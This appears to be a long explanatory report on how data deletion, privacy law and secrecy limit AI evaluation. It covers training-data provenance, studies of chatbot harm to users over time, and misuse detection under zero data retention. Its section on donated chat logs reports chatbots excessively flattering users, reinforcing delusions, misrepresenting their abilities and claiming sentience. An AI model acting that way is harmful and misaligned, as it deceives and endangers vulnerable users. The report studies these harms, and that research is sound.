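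Storage limitation could still hinder tracing if a company finds it easier to delete a whole corpus than to remove personal data from billions of documents. That would be the company's choice, since the rule applies only to data that identifies people. Copyright claims, illegal content and commercial secrecy are bigger reasons why evaluators cannot get the text.

### Withdrawing a public dataset

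LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion links to captioned images, was an important public resource for studying image models. On 19 December 2023, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION had removed 2,236 links, which it identified by comparing hashes of its links and images with lists from child protection organisations. It had calculated the image hashes in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could find the suspect images without opening them.

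Privacy was a minor reason for the removals. Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed those too, although it could confirm the problem in only some. As a precaution, it also removed about 65 million other links in one version of the dataset and 176 million in a stricter one.

Researchers went without the official LAION dataset for eight months, then got back at least 97 per cent of it. The missing records matter little for most questions about what an image model learned, but anyone studying whether the illegal images had taught a model something harmful would need the records LAION removed. The law keeps those from researchers for good reasons, and relaxing data minimization rules would not make them available again.

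LAION-5B stores links to images rather than the images themselves, so it also loses evidence as images disappear from the web, even when no one deletes a record. LAION thinks about 1,200 of the 2,236 links it removed were probably already dead. Ordinary images disappear too, which makes the list of links a less reliable record of what a model was trained on.

### Destroying files after a copyright claim

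Copyright claims can lead to much larger deletions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files and every copy made from them within 30 days of final judgment. It may keep books it scanned itself and anything another legal duty requires it to preserve.

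The judge entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, which gave Anthropic until 19 August to destroy any files not under a preservation duty. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), some class members also asked for AI models to be deleted, but the court found that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic therefore does not have to destroy any model.

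That combination is generally the worst for provenance, because the model remains but the text that might explain it is gone. In this case the loss is probably modest. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of the two collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The books also exist elsewhere, unlike a private email that a company has erased. The settlement produced a list of 482,460 works, with titles and identifying numbers, that an investigator could use to find other copies. The list is not a full inventory of the files, because it includes only books that met the settlement's conditions.

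The parties agreed to the destruction and the court approved it, so the case sets no precedent for other developers. But destruction is a common remedy in copyright disputes, according to IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, and other developers could face similar demands. Lawsuits can also delay deletion while they last, because a company usually has to preserve evidence.

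### Keeping the corpus secret

Many developers still have their training text but do not let outsiders search it. Stella Biderman, who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, told Fortune (2025) that companies avoid disclosing how they train their models for competitive reasons and because of copyright risk. The threat of a copyright claim can therefore keep outsiders from examining a corpus even if no court orders it destroyed.

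O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. An outside evaluator can test such a company's model for hazardous knowledge but cannot tell whether a good result came from the filter or from later training that taught the model to refuse. The difference matters because safeguards added later are much easier to undo.

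Secrecy is the most serious of the four obstacles because it blocks every tracing method for an entire corpus. Repealing storage limitation would not end that secrecy. A developer can make trillions of tokens of web text searchable, as Ai2 has done with its open corpus, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes any personal, copyrighted or toxic material in the text easier to find.

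### What the EU training-content summary provides

EU law requires some disclosure. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

- the main public datasets, and a general description of private ones
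- the web crawlers used, the period of collection and the kinds of content collected
- the top 10 per cent of web domains, ranked by how much content the provider took from each (smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or the top 1,000)
- whether the provider trained on its users' data or on text generated by other models
- some of the steps taken to process the data, including the removal of illegal content.

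This can help an evaluator narrow down the possible sources. If a hazardous finding was first published after the provider finished collecting and training on data, the model cannot have learned it from that publication. If the summary names a public dataset, the evaluator can search a copy of it. Any specialist website among the listed domains is also worth checking.

But the summary omits most of what the three methods need. The Commission does not require providers to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. A small website with a few hazardous pages would probably fall outside the top 10 per cent of domains. A large scientific archive would probably be on the list, but the summary would not show which of its papers the provider used or whether a filter removed the dangerous ones. An evaluator cannot use the summary to search the training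 data for a phrase, calculate a document's influence or train a comparison model.

Providers were also slow to publish their training-data summaries. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began only a year later, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Fines can now reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so more summaries should follow. The Commission's AI Office will check that providers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether they trained on any particular work.

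## Studying harm to users over time

Training text can help explain what a model knows, but not how months of talking to it affect a person. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about physics in January, tells it in March that he has made a great discovery, and by May has left his job to work on it and hardly sleeps. Someone who read only one evening's chat might think he was planning a novel and miss how much he had changed since January.

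To find out whether the chatbot contributed, an evaluator needs records of the user's conversations over all those months, linked by a code. These show whether the chatbot praised the discovery before or after he became convinced of it. The evaluator also needs to measure an outcome outside the chat, for instance with a survey or a clinical assessment, because the user may never tell the chatbot that he lost his job. People also develop delusions, grow lonely or harm themselves without using a chatbot, so the evaluator needs a comparison group.

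Privacy rules make it harder to get long user histories, clinical outcomes and comparison groups. Storage limitation restricts how long personal data can be kept, clinical outcomes are special category data and so face stricter rules, and a comparison group requires collecting the same records from people who have reported no problem. Researchers have therefore settled for designs that each lack at least one of the three.

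| Design | Follows one person? | Outcome outside the chat? | Comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting signals in one week of chats | No | No | Other chats only |
| Labelling heavy users' chats for months | Yes | Only for those who answer a survey | Ordinary users |
| Randomised trial | Yes, while it lasts | Yes | Yes, by random assignment |
| Surveys a year apart | At two points | Yes | People who use AI differently |
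| Chats donated by people who report harm | As far as their chats survive | Mostly their own account | None |

### What a short retention window removes

Suppose a chatbot company deletes every conversation after 30 days, and the time from first use to harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days. Under this assumption, a person who will eventually come to harm is as likely to do so tomorrow whether he started last week or last year. The share of cases that appear within t days of first use is:

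share = 1 − e^(−t/90)

For 30 days this gives 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28 per cent. In the other 72 per cent of cases, the company has already deleted the earliest conversations before anyone knows to look for them. Longer windows save more:

| Retention window | Cases in which the first conversation still exists when harm appears |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% |
| 90 days | 63% |
| 180 days | 86% |
| 365 days | 98% |

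These figures hold only if someone notices the harm at once. If the man's family contacts the company two weeks later, a 30-day window leaves only 16 days of records from before the harm, and the share falls to 16 per cent.

The complete histories that remain are also unrepresentative, because they cover only people who came to harm quickly. Among people who come to harm within 30 days, the average time to harm is about 14 days. An evaluator who studied only these histories would conclude that harm takes two weeks on average, when the true average is three months, and might then plan a trial far too short to detect it.

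The 90-day mean is only an illustration, and the exponential curve somewhat favors short windows because it places many cases early. If harm can happen only after weeks of build-up, a 30-day window would miss even more cases.

### What companies keep

Most consumer chatbots don't delete on such a strict schedule. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), when a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, the company removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. It can keep other chats much longer. For businesses that build products on its models, OpenAI clears inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, or never logs them if the business has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. The maker of a companion app built on these models might therefore have a user's whole history while OpenAI has only the last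 month of it.

King, Klyman and colleagues compared the policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as of May 2025 in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely, so the records needed to study harm often exist. Purpose limitation rules determine whether anyone may use them for that study, and a company that keeps chats to improve its products has not necessarily told users that researchers will look through them for signs of mental illness.

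### When people who delete their chats differ

When users control deletion, the gaps in the record depend on who chooses to delete. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 1,000 come to harm, and heavy users are at greater risk. Ten per cent of unharmed users delete their chats, compared with 60 per cent of harmed heavy users and 20 per cent of other harmed users.

| | Heavy users | Other users |
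|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Harmed | 400 | 600 |
| **True rate of harm** | 2.00% | 0.75% |
| Harmed, chats survive | 160 | 480 |
| Unharmed, chats survive | 17,640 | 71,460 |
| **Rate of harm in surviving chats** | 0.90% | 0.67% |

In the surviving chats, the overall rate of harm appears to be 0.71 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The comparison between heavy users and other users is even less accurate. Heavy users are 2.7 times as likely to come to harm, but they appear only 1.3 times as likely. Collecting more chats would not correct these errors.

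The direction of this bias is hard to guess. The closest evidence comes from chat donation, where people choose whether to share their chats rather than whether to delete them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 Character.AI users who donated their chat logs with survey participants who did not. People were more likely to donate if they had lower well-being, were single, had used the chatbot for longer or confided in it more, but the most intensive users were less likely to donate. A study of the donated logs alone would have had too many unhappy people and too few of the heaviest users.

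The researchers could adjust for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results. They could do this only because they had survey answers from the people who kept their logs private. A chatbot company could prepare for a rougher correction by counting deletions, grouped by users' length of membership and amount of use, before it erases the records.

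### Counting signals in one week of chats

The simplest study design is to count the worrying conversations in a single week. OpenAI published estimates of this kind in October 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people.

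A weekly count cannot show whether these are the same 1.2 million people every week. They could be a stable group with a lasting attachment, or they could change completely each week, in which case more than 12 million people would pass through such a state in ten weeks, most of them briefly. These two situations call for different responses.

Small percentages are also sensitive to classifier errors. Suppose a classifier identifies every attached user but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The measured rate would be 0.25 per cent instead of 0.15, and two in five of the flagged users would be false alarms. To check for such errors, researchers need to reread the conversations, which they can't do once the conversations have been deleted.

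### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Anthropic's tool for studying its users' conversations is called Clio. Sharma and colleagues used it for their study of disempowerment. Clio works roughly as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
2. The system converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
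3. It reports a group only if the group is large enough.
4. A language model summarises each group, and automated checks look for details that could identify someone.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its staff cannot read the raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

Sharma and colleagues added two stages at the start. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, keeping almost 90 per cent of those with moderate or severe signs of the problems under study. Another rated how serious each remaining conversation was. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted view of reality and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted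 against their own values.

The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude about it. They also can't tell whether Claude created users' false beliefs or went along with beliefs they already had. In the conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common pattern was that the user sought out the distortion and built on it while Claude agreed, which is consistent with either explanation.

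Researchers cannot use Clio's group totals to track individual users over time. If a group about being under surveillance contains 1,000 conversations in January and 1,000 in February, researchers cannot tell from the totals whether the same people came back, or whether the January users got better or stopped using Claude because they were in hospital. Minimum group sizes also hide the rarest patterns, which may be the most serious. If the minimum were 100 conversations, a new and dangerous kind of delusion that affected 40 users would not appear in the results.

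Researchers also cannot use the totals to answer new questions. Suppose psychiatrists discover next year that talk of sleeplessness is an early warning sign of delusions. The old descriptions will mention sleep only if someone asked for it, and Anthropic cannot rerun Clio on conversations it has deleted.

These limits are partly a choice. Anthropic runs another version of Clio to improve its safety systems, and a small number of authorised staff can link that version's results to individual accounts.

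### Storing labels instead of text

A company can study users over time without keeping what they wrote. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to check over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. For this part of the project, they stored only the resulting labels, linked to each user's internal ID.

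The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Anyone among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on a given day joined the group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. For three months, the researchers tracked the group's roughly 6,000 members who spoke mostly English. They fitted a straight line to the daily share of each person's conversations that contained a given cue. The line was flat or falling for most people, but it rose for a small number. The researchers could not have identified this minority from a single week's totals.

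Phang and colleagues could not explain the rise because they knew almost nothing about these users' lives. They could not have told a user drawn in by the chatbot from one whose divorce had left him with nobody else to talk to. Among the roughly 400 people with both labels and survey answers, those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional cues in their chats, but this does not show whether the friendship or the emotional talk came first.

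Labels expose much less than transcripts, and a company could reasonably keep them longer. But like Clio's summaries, they cover only the questions someone asked at the time. They are also still personal data. In the EU, a label that marks an account's user as lonely or vulnerable could well count as health data, which is special category data.

### Running a randomised trial

Random assignment is the best way to establish cause because it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what the researchers changed. The same project included a 28-day trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Participants agreed to have their conversations analysed and filled in questionnaires about loneliness, time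 with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Shi and colleagues apparently analysed this trial too.

At the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but also spent less time with other people. The trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. Phang and colleagues say they would include a group without a chatbot if they ran the trial again.

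People who used ChatGPT the most were more dependent on it and less sociable by the end, but the researchers had not assigned how much each person used it. Participants who were less sociable at the start also tended to use it slightly more, which may explain part of the link. Voice users did better than text users once the researchers adjusted for how long people had talked, but the assigned mode may have affected how long they talked. Adjusting for something the treatment can change gives up part of the benefit of random assignment.

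Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial. If those who found the daily conversations upsetting were more likely to leave, the results are too favourable.

Trials of this size also cannot study severe harm. If a chatbot pushed one user in 2,000 into a delusion within a month, a trial of 981 people would average about half a case and would probably have none. A larger trial would raise an ethical problem, because researchers should not randomly assign people to a chatbot they expect to cause delusions. They can randomise milder features, such as tone, and measure milder outcomes.

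### Following people for a year

A study of four or five weeks may be too short to detect even common harms. In 2024, researchers asked 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations every day for five weeks, while another 60 carried on as normal. The chatbot group grew more attached to the AI, but neither group became measurably more dependent on it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 participants again a year later and linked their new answers to the old ones.

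People with stronger motives for using AI in 2024 reported more problematic use in 2025, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. This held for every kind of motive, including getting information. The purposes people used AI for explained more of the link than how often they used it, and emotional use was the main warning sign. If that is right, a company that monitors only heavy use will miss some of the people at risk.

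Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end of the study, so some participants may already have had the problem in 2024. They also had no chat logs and relied on participants' memories of their use.

The Character.AI study, *Living with AI Companions*, was about as long and had a similar gap. Users who stayed socially engaged with their chatbots over the year tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The effects were small. The researchers measured time with people and well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first.

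Long studies of this kind depend on keeping identifiable data. Suh and colleagues could run theirs because the earlier team still had a way to contact participants and match their answers. Participants had agreed to be contacted and separately consented to having their answers linked. A team that deletes its contact list when an experiment ends cannot follow up with participants.

### Studying chats that people donate

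The most detailed evidence on severe harm comes from people who share their own conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, had a language model label every message, and checked a sample by hand.

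Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages flattered or agreed with the user excessively. Conversations tended to continue for about twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest or close friendship. All 19 users received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient.

Unlike Clio's totals, histories this long can show the order of events. But there is no comparison group, so excessive agreement might be just as common in the chats of people who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues also warn that their 28 labels cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others. Most participants had no formal diagnosis on record, and many logs covered only part of a person's chatbot use. The people with the worst outcomes may also have been unable to take part.

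Even with a user's complete history, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that the user and the chatbot produce a conversation together. A person who already half believes he is a prophet writes differently from someone who is curious about religion, and so gets different replies. This means that people who received flattering replies were already different from people who did not. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising the chatbot's replies, but not in conversations that have already happened.

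A comparison group can be fairly easy to find, because people can obtain their own data and share it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people gave researchers their ChatGPT histories, which they had obtained through the GDPR's right of access, which lets anyone demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of privacy risks, 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated histories that ran from their first use of ChatGPT to February 2026. Software removed names and places as the files arrived.

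Neither collection is likely to contain many severe cases. At the 0.15 per cent rate of attachment that OpenAI reports for a typical week, about two of those 1,252 people would show it. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots for behaviour linked to delusions, similarly argues that general chat datasets miss the long conversations of vulnerable users.

An evaluator could combine the two sources in a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have come to harm with those of similar people who have not. For each person who reports harm, the evaluator would pick several ordinary donors of similar age who had used the same chatbot for as long, then compare what the chatbot told each of them in their first month. This would still not prove that flattery causes harm, but it would show whether early flattery is more common among people who later report harm. The study would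 need everyone's first month of chats, which a 30-day deletion rule would have erased in most cases.

Donation also filters the sample at more than one stage. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. The follow-up could use 425 of those participants' histories, 15 per cent of the original group. The follow-up's consent form did not specifically mention linking new answers to the earlier donation. Suh and colleagues' separate consent for linking is the better model, especially when chats concern someone's mental health.

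### When a court overrode deletion

In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT logs, so for several months the company had to keep conversations that its users had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organisations later joined the case. They wanted the logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work.

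The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free and paid, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own products. It did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could see it, solely to meet legal obligations. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it would still hold some data from April to September 2025, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain.

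The news organisations also sought older chats, first asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million (The Decoder, 2025). *OpenAI vs New York Times* describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed before anyone reviewed the chats. After the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case and that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people outside it. OpenAI complied after the district judge ruled on its appeal, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

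The Times called OpenAI's privacy argument fear-mongering. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Government in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. That is a fair criticism of the older chats, which OpenAI had kept anyway. It is a weaker criticism when applied to the preservation order, which forced the company to break its promise to erase chats that users had deleted.

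In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They allege, among other things, that OpenAI deleted ChatGPT logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on the main question of whether training on the articles was lawful (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

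The data from April to September 2025 would be unusually valuable for research on harm. It spans up to six months, long enough under the earlier assumption to catch up to 86 per cent of cases among people who started at the beginning. It could also include chats that users had deleted, which researchers could compare with the chats users kept to measure deletion bias directly. However, the legal hold rules out such research, because the company may use the data only for legal obligations. The 20 million older chats would be much less useful even if researchers could have them, because they are a random sample of conversations rather than of people and so seldom contain enough from any one person to follow that person over time.

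A court can override deletion for a lawsuit, so a legislature could presumably do the same for safety research. But OpenAI's objection would apply too. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, so keeping everyone's chats would mean storing more than a thousand unremarkable conversations for each one of interest. A study of volunteers who let the company keep their chats for a year and answer surveys along the way would be much easier to defend. However, people losing touch with reality may be the least likely to sign up.

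## Detecting misuse spread over many conversations

Developers have to monitor ordinary traffic to catch people who use a model to commit crimes, because those people will not volunteer their chats for a study. Some serious misuse is visible only when a developer compares many requests, and under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement the developer keeps no requests to compare. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each looked for a solution to this problem for their business customers.

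### Why one request proves little

Most requests that could help a cyberattack also have innocent uses. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A system administrator might ask either question as part of routine work.

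Bayes' rule shows how such weak evidence adds up. Suppose one user in 100,000 is misusing a model, and a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as likely to come from a misuser as from anyone else. Each such request multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.5:

odds after n requests = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 1.5ⁿ

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

| Linked requests | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
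| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3.2% |
| 28 | 46% |
| 29 | 56% |
| 40 | 99% |

One request raises the probability that a user is misusing the model from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 67,000, which would not justify any action. After 29 linked requests, misuse is more likely than not. A system that receives the same 29 requests but cannot link them has 29 separate cases, each with a probability of about 1 in 67,000.

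The calculation assumes that requests are independent among misusers, and separately among everyone else, meaning that within each group one request doesn't help predict the next. Real requests often break this assumption. A security tester hired to find a company's weaknesses may send dozens of suspicious-looking requests for a single innocent reason, so a detector that treated them as independent would wrongly flag many honest professionals. If every three requests carried only as much evidence as one, 30 requests would count as ten, and the probability of misuse would be 0.06 per cent instead of 66 per cent.

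A provider could keep a running score for each user and delete every prompt. Under its ordinary ZDR agreements, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers, though not the inputs and outputs. But a question about remote access should get a higher score if the same user asked yesterday about a weakness in the same company's software, and a classifier can connect the two only if there is a record of what yesterday's question was about. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something.

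### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, initially Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements had to give up ZDR wherever they used these models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Consumer accounts did not change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The reason for the requirement, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that espionage and extortion campaigns may be detectable only when classifiers can examine many requests together.

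By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days, except what the law required it to keep.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It also predicted that customers would dislike the rule, and that the rule could hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

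Customers disliked the retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt them. Contracts and confidentiality duties were probably a harder obstacle than the GDPR, which Willing partly blames. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data for 30 days if a stated purpose requires it. But a bank that let Anthropic hold its data would have had to notify its own customers, rework its contracts and satisfy its internal rules on storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports. They could accept automated monitoring and human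 review if their own staff did the review.

Anthropic makes a strong case for keeping data for some time but a weak one for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security notes that the company argued only for "a meaningful period of time". The right length depends on how quickly real misuse unfolds, and Anthropic gave no figures on that when it defended the rule.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

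On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to link requests while still offering ZDR. The consultancy Convective went through OpenAI's implementation guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Together with OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it gives this picture of how PSP works:

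1. A safety classifier checks each interaction.
2. If the classifier refers the interaction for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
3. The system writes this record to the customer's own cloud storage, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
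5. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

The customer must not set its storage to delete the records early, so a 30-day record of some conversations still exists, and "zero" describes only what OpenAI holds. Storage limitation applies to the customer's copy as it would to OpenAI's. A hospital that uses PSP must therefore justify and protect a store of sensitive conversations that it might otherwise never have created. But the data stays with an organisation that patients already trust with their records, which is better than sending it to another company.

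The second step could limit what PSP detects. A classifier that looks at one interaction at a time helps decide which interactions the system stores, and each request in the worked example is almost uninformative on its own. PSP can link the requests only if the classifier refers interactions on very slight suspicion or the sampling policy keeps a large share of the rest. OpenAI gave neither the threshold nor the sampling rate in its preview. A lower threshold would improve detection but require the customer to store more conversations.

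### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, which the customer can keep in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. The systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

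According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks, helped shape the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Wells Fargo's head of information security said the bank had received exactly what it asked for. Help Net Security points out that these were large buyers who chose to take part. Their approval is therefore better evidence that EFS suits regulated companies than that it catches misuse.

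EFS was not ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 in the meantime. Its real-time classifiers still checked their traffic, but Anthropic could no longer compare stored conversations from these customers, an ability it had described as essential weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the offer to customers' internal business applications and lets the company withdraw it, for example in response to misuse.

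Anthropic may have judged that selected companies using the model internally posed little risk, or it may have given in to commercial pressure after OpenAI's preview. Both may be true, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered. Anthropic also can't work out later how much misuse it missed among these customers, because it did not keep the conversations.

### What the companies have rolled out

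OpenAI began releasing PSP to customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. It had promised a technical white paper that month. By late November OpenAI was referring customers, in its developer documentation, to an appendix of the paper, so the paper exists, but the reference doesn't show whether OpenAI released it by the end of September.

According to the same documentation, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after written notice. Under one arrangement, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted form on infrastructure it manages, and humans review it only if the law requires them to. Under another, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its classifier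 flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

EFS entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It works with Anthropic's own platform and with Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The 30-day rule remains the default for the most capable models. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to that list on 9 November, but eligible customers can still use ZDR with it during the transition.

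### How the designs differ

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | PSP with ZDR | EFS with customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer can hold a key that OpenAI needs to read a record | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What reaches the developer's staff | Flagged conversations | The category and severity of an alert | No prompts or outputs |
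| Who reviews flags | A few approved Anthropic employees | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the signal | The customer |

Customers are often the best reviewers. If a thief uses a login stolen from a bank, each request may look normal to Anthropic, but the bank can ask the employee whose name is on the account. The bank can also tell whether an AI agent had permission to open a particular database. However, the bank has to employ people to deal with the alerts. Gogia says the burden of investigation has moved to the customer, not gone away.

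Customer review works badly if the customer is misusing the model. A company using Claude to break into its competitors' systems would receive the alerts about its own attack. OpenAI at least learns an alert's category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic still applies its usage policy and real-time classifiers, but its announcement of EFS doesn't mention its staff receiving similar information. Restricting EFS to eligible organisations reduces this risk, but a group within an eligible organisation could still misuse the model.

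Separate storage could also hide misuse that involves several customers. Pogorelec cites a September report by Anthropic on an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. Both companies describe detecting patterns across accounts, but they have not made clear in their announcements whether this includes accounts of different customers. Secure multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data, could in principle link activity across customers.

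### Counting false alarms

A detector can run on conversations that no one at the developer reads, but someone has to check which of its flags are right to measure how well it works.

Misuse is rare, so small differences in a detector's accuracy matter a great deal. Suppose a service has ten million users, 100 of whom are misusing it, and a detector catches 90 of them. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 100 is then right, and reviewers would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, it produces about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of its flags are right, which is accurate enough to be useful.

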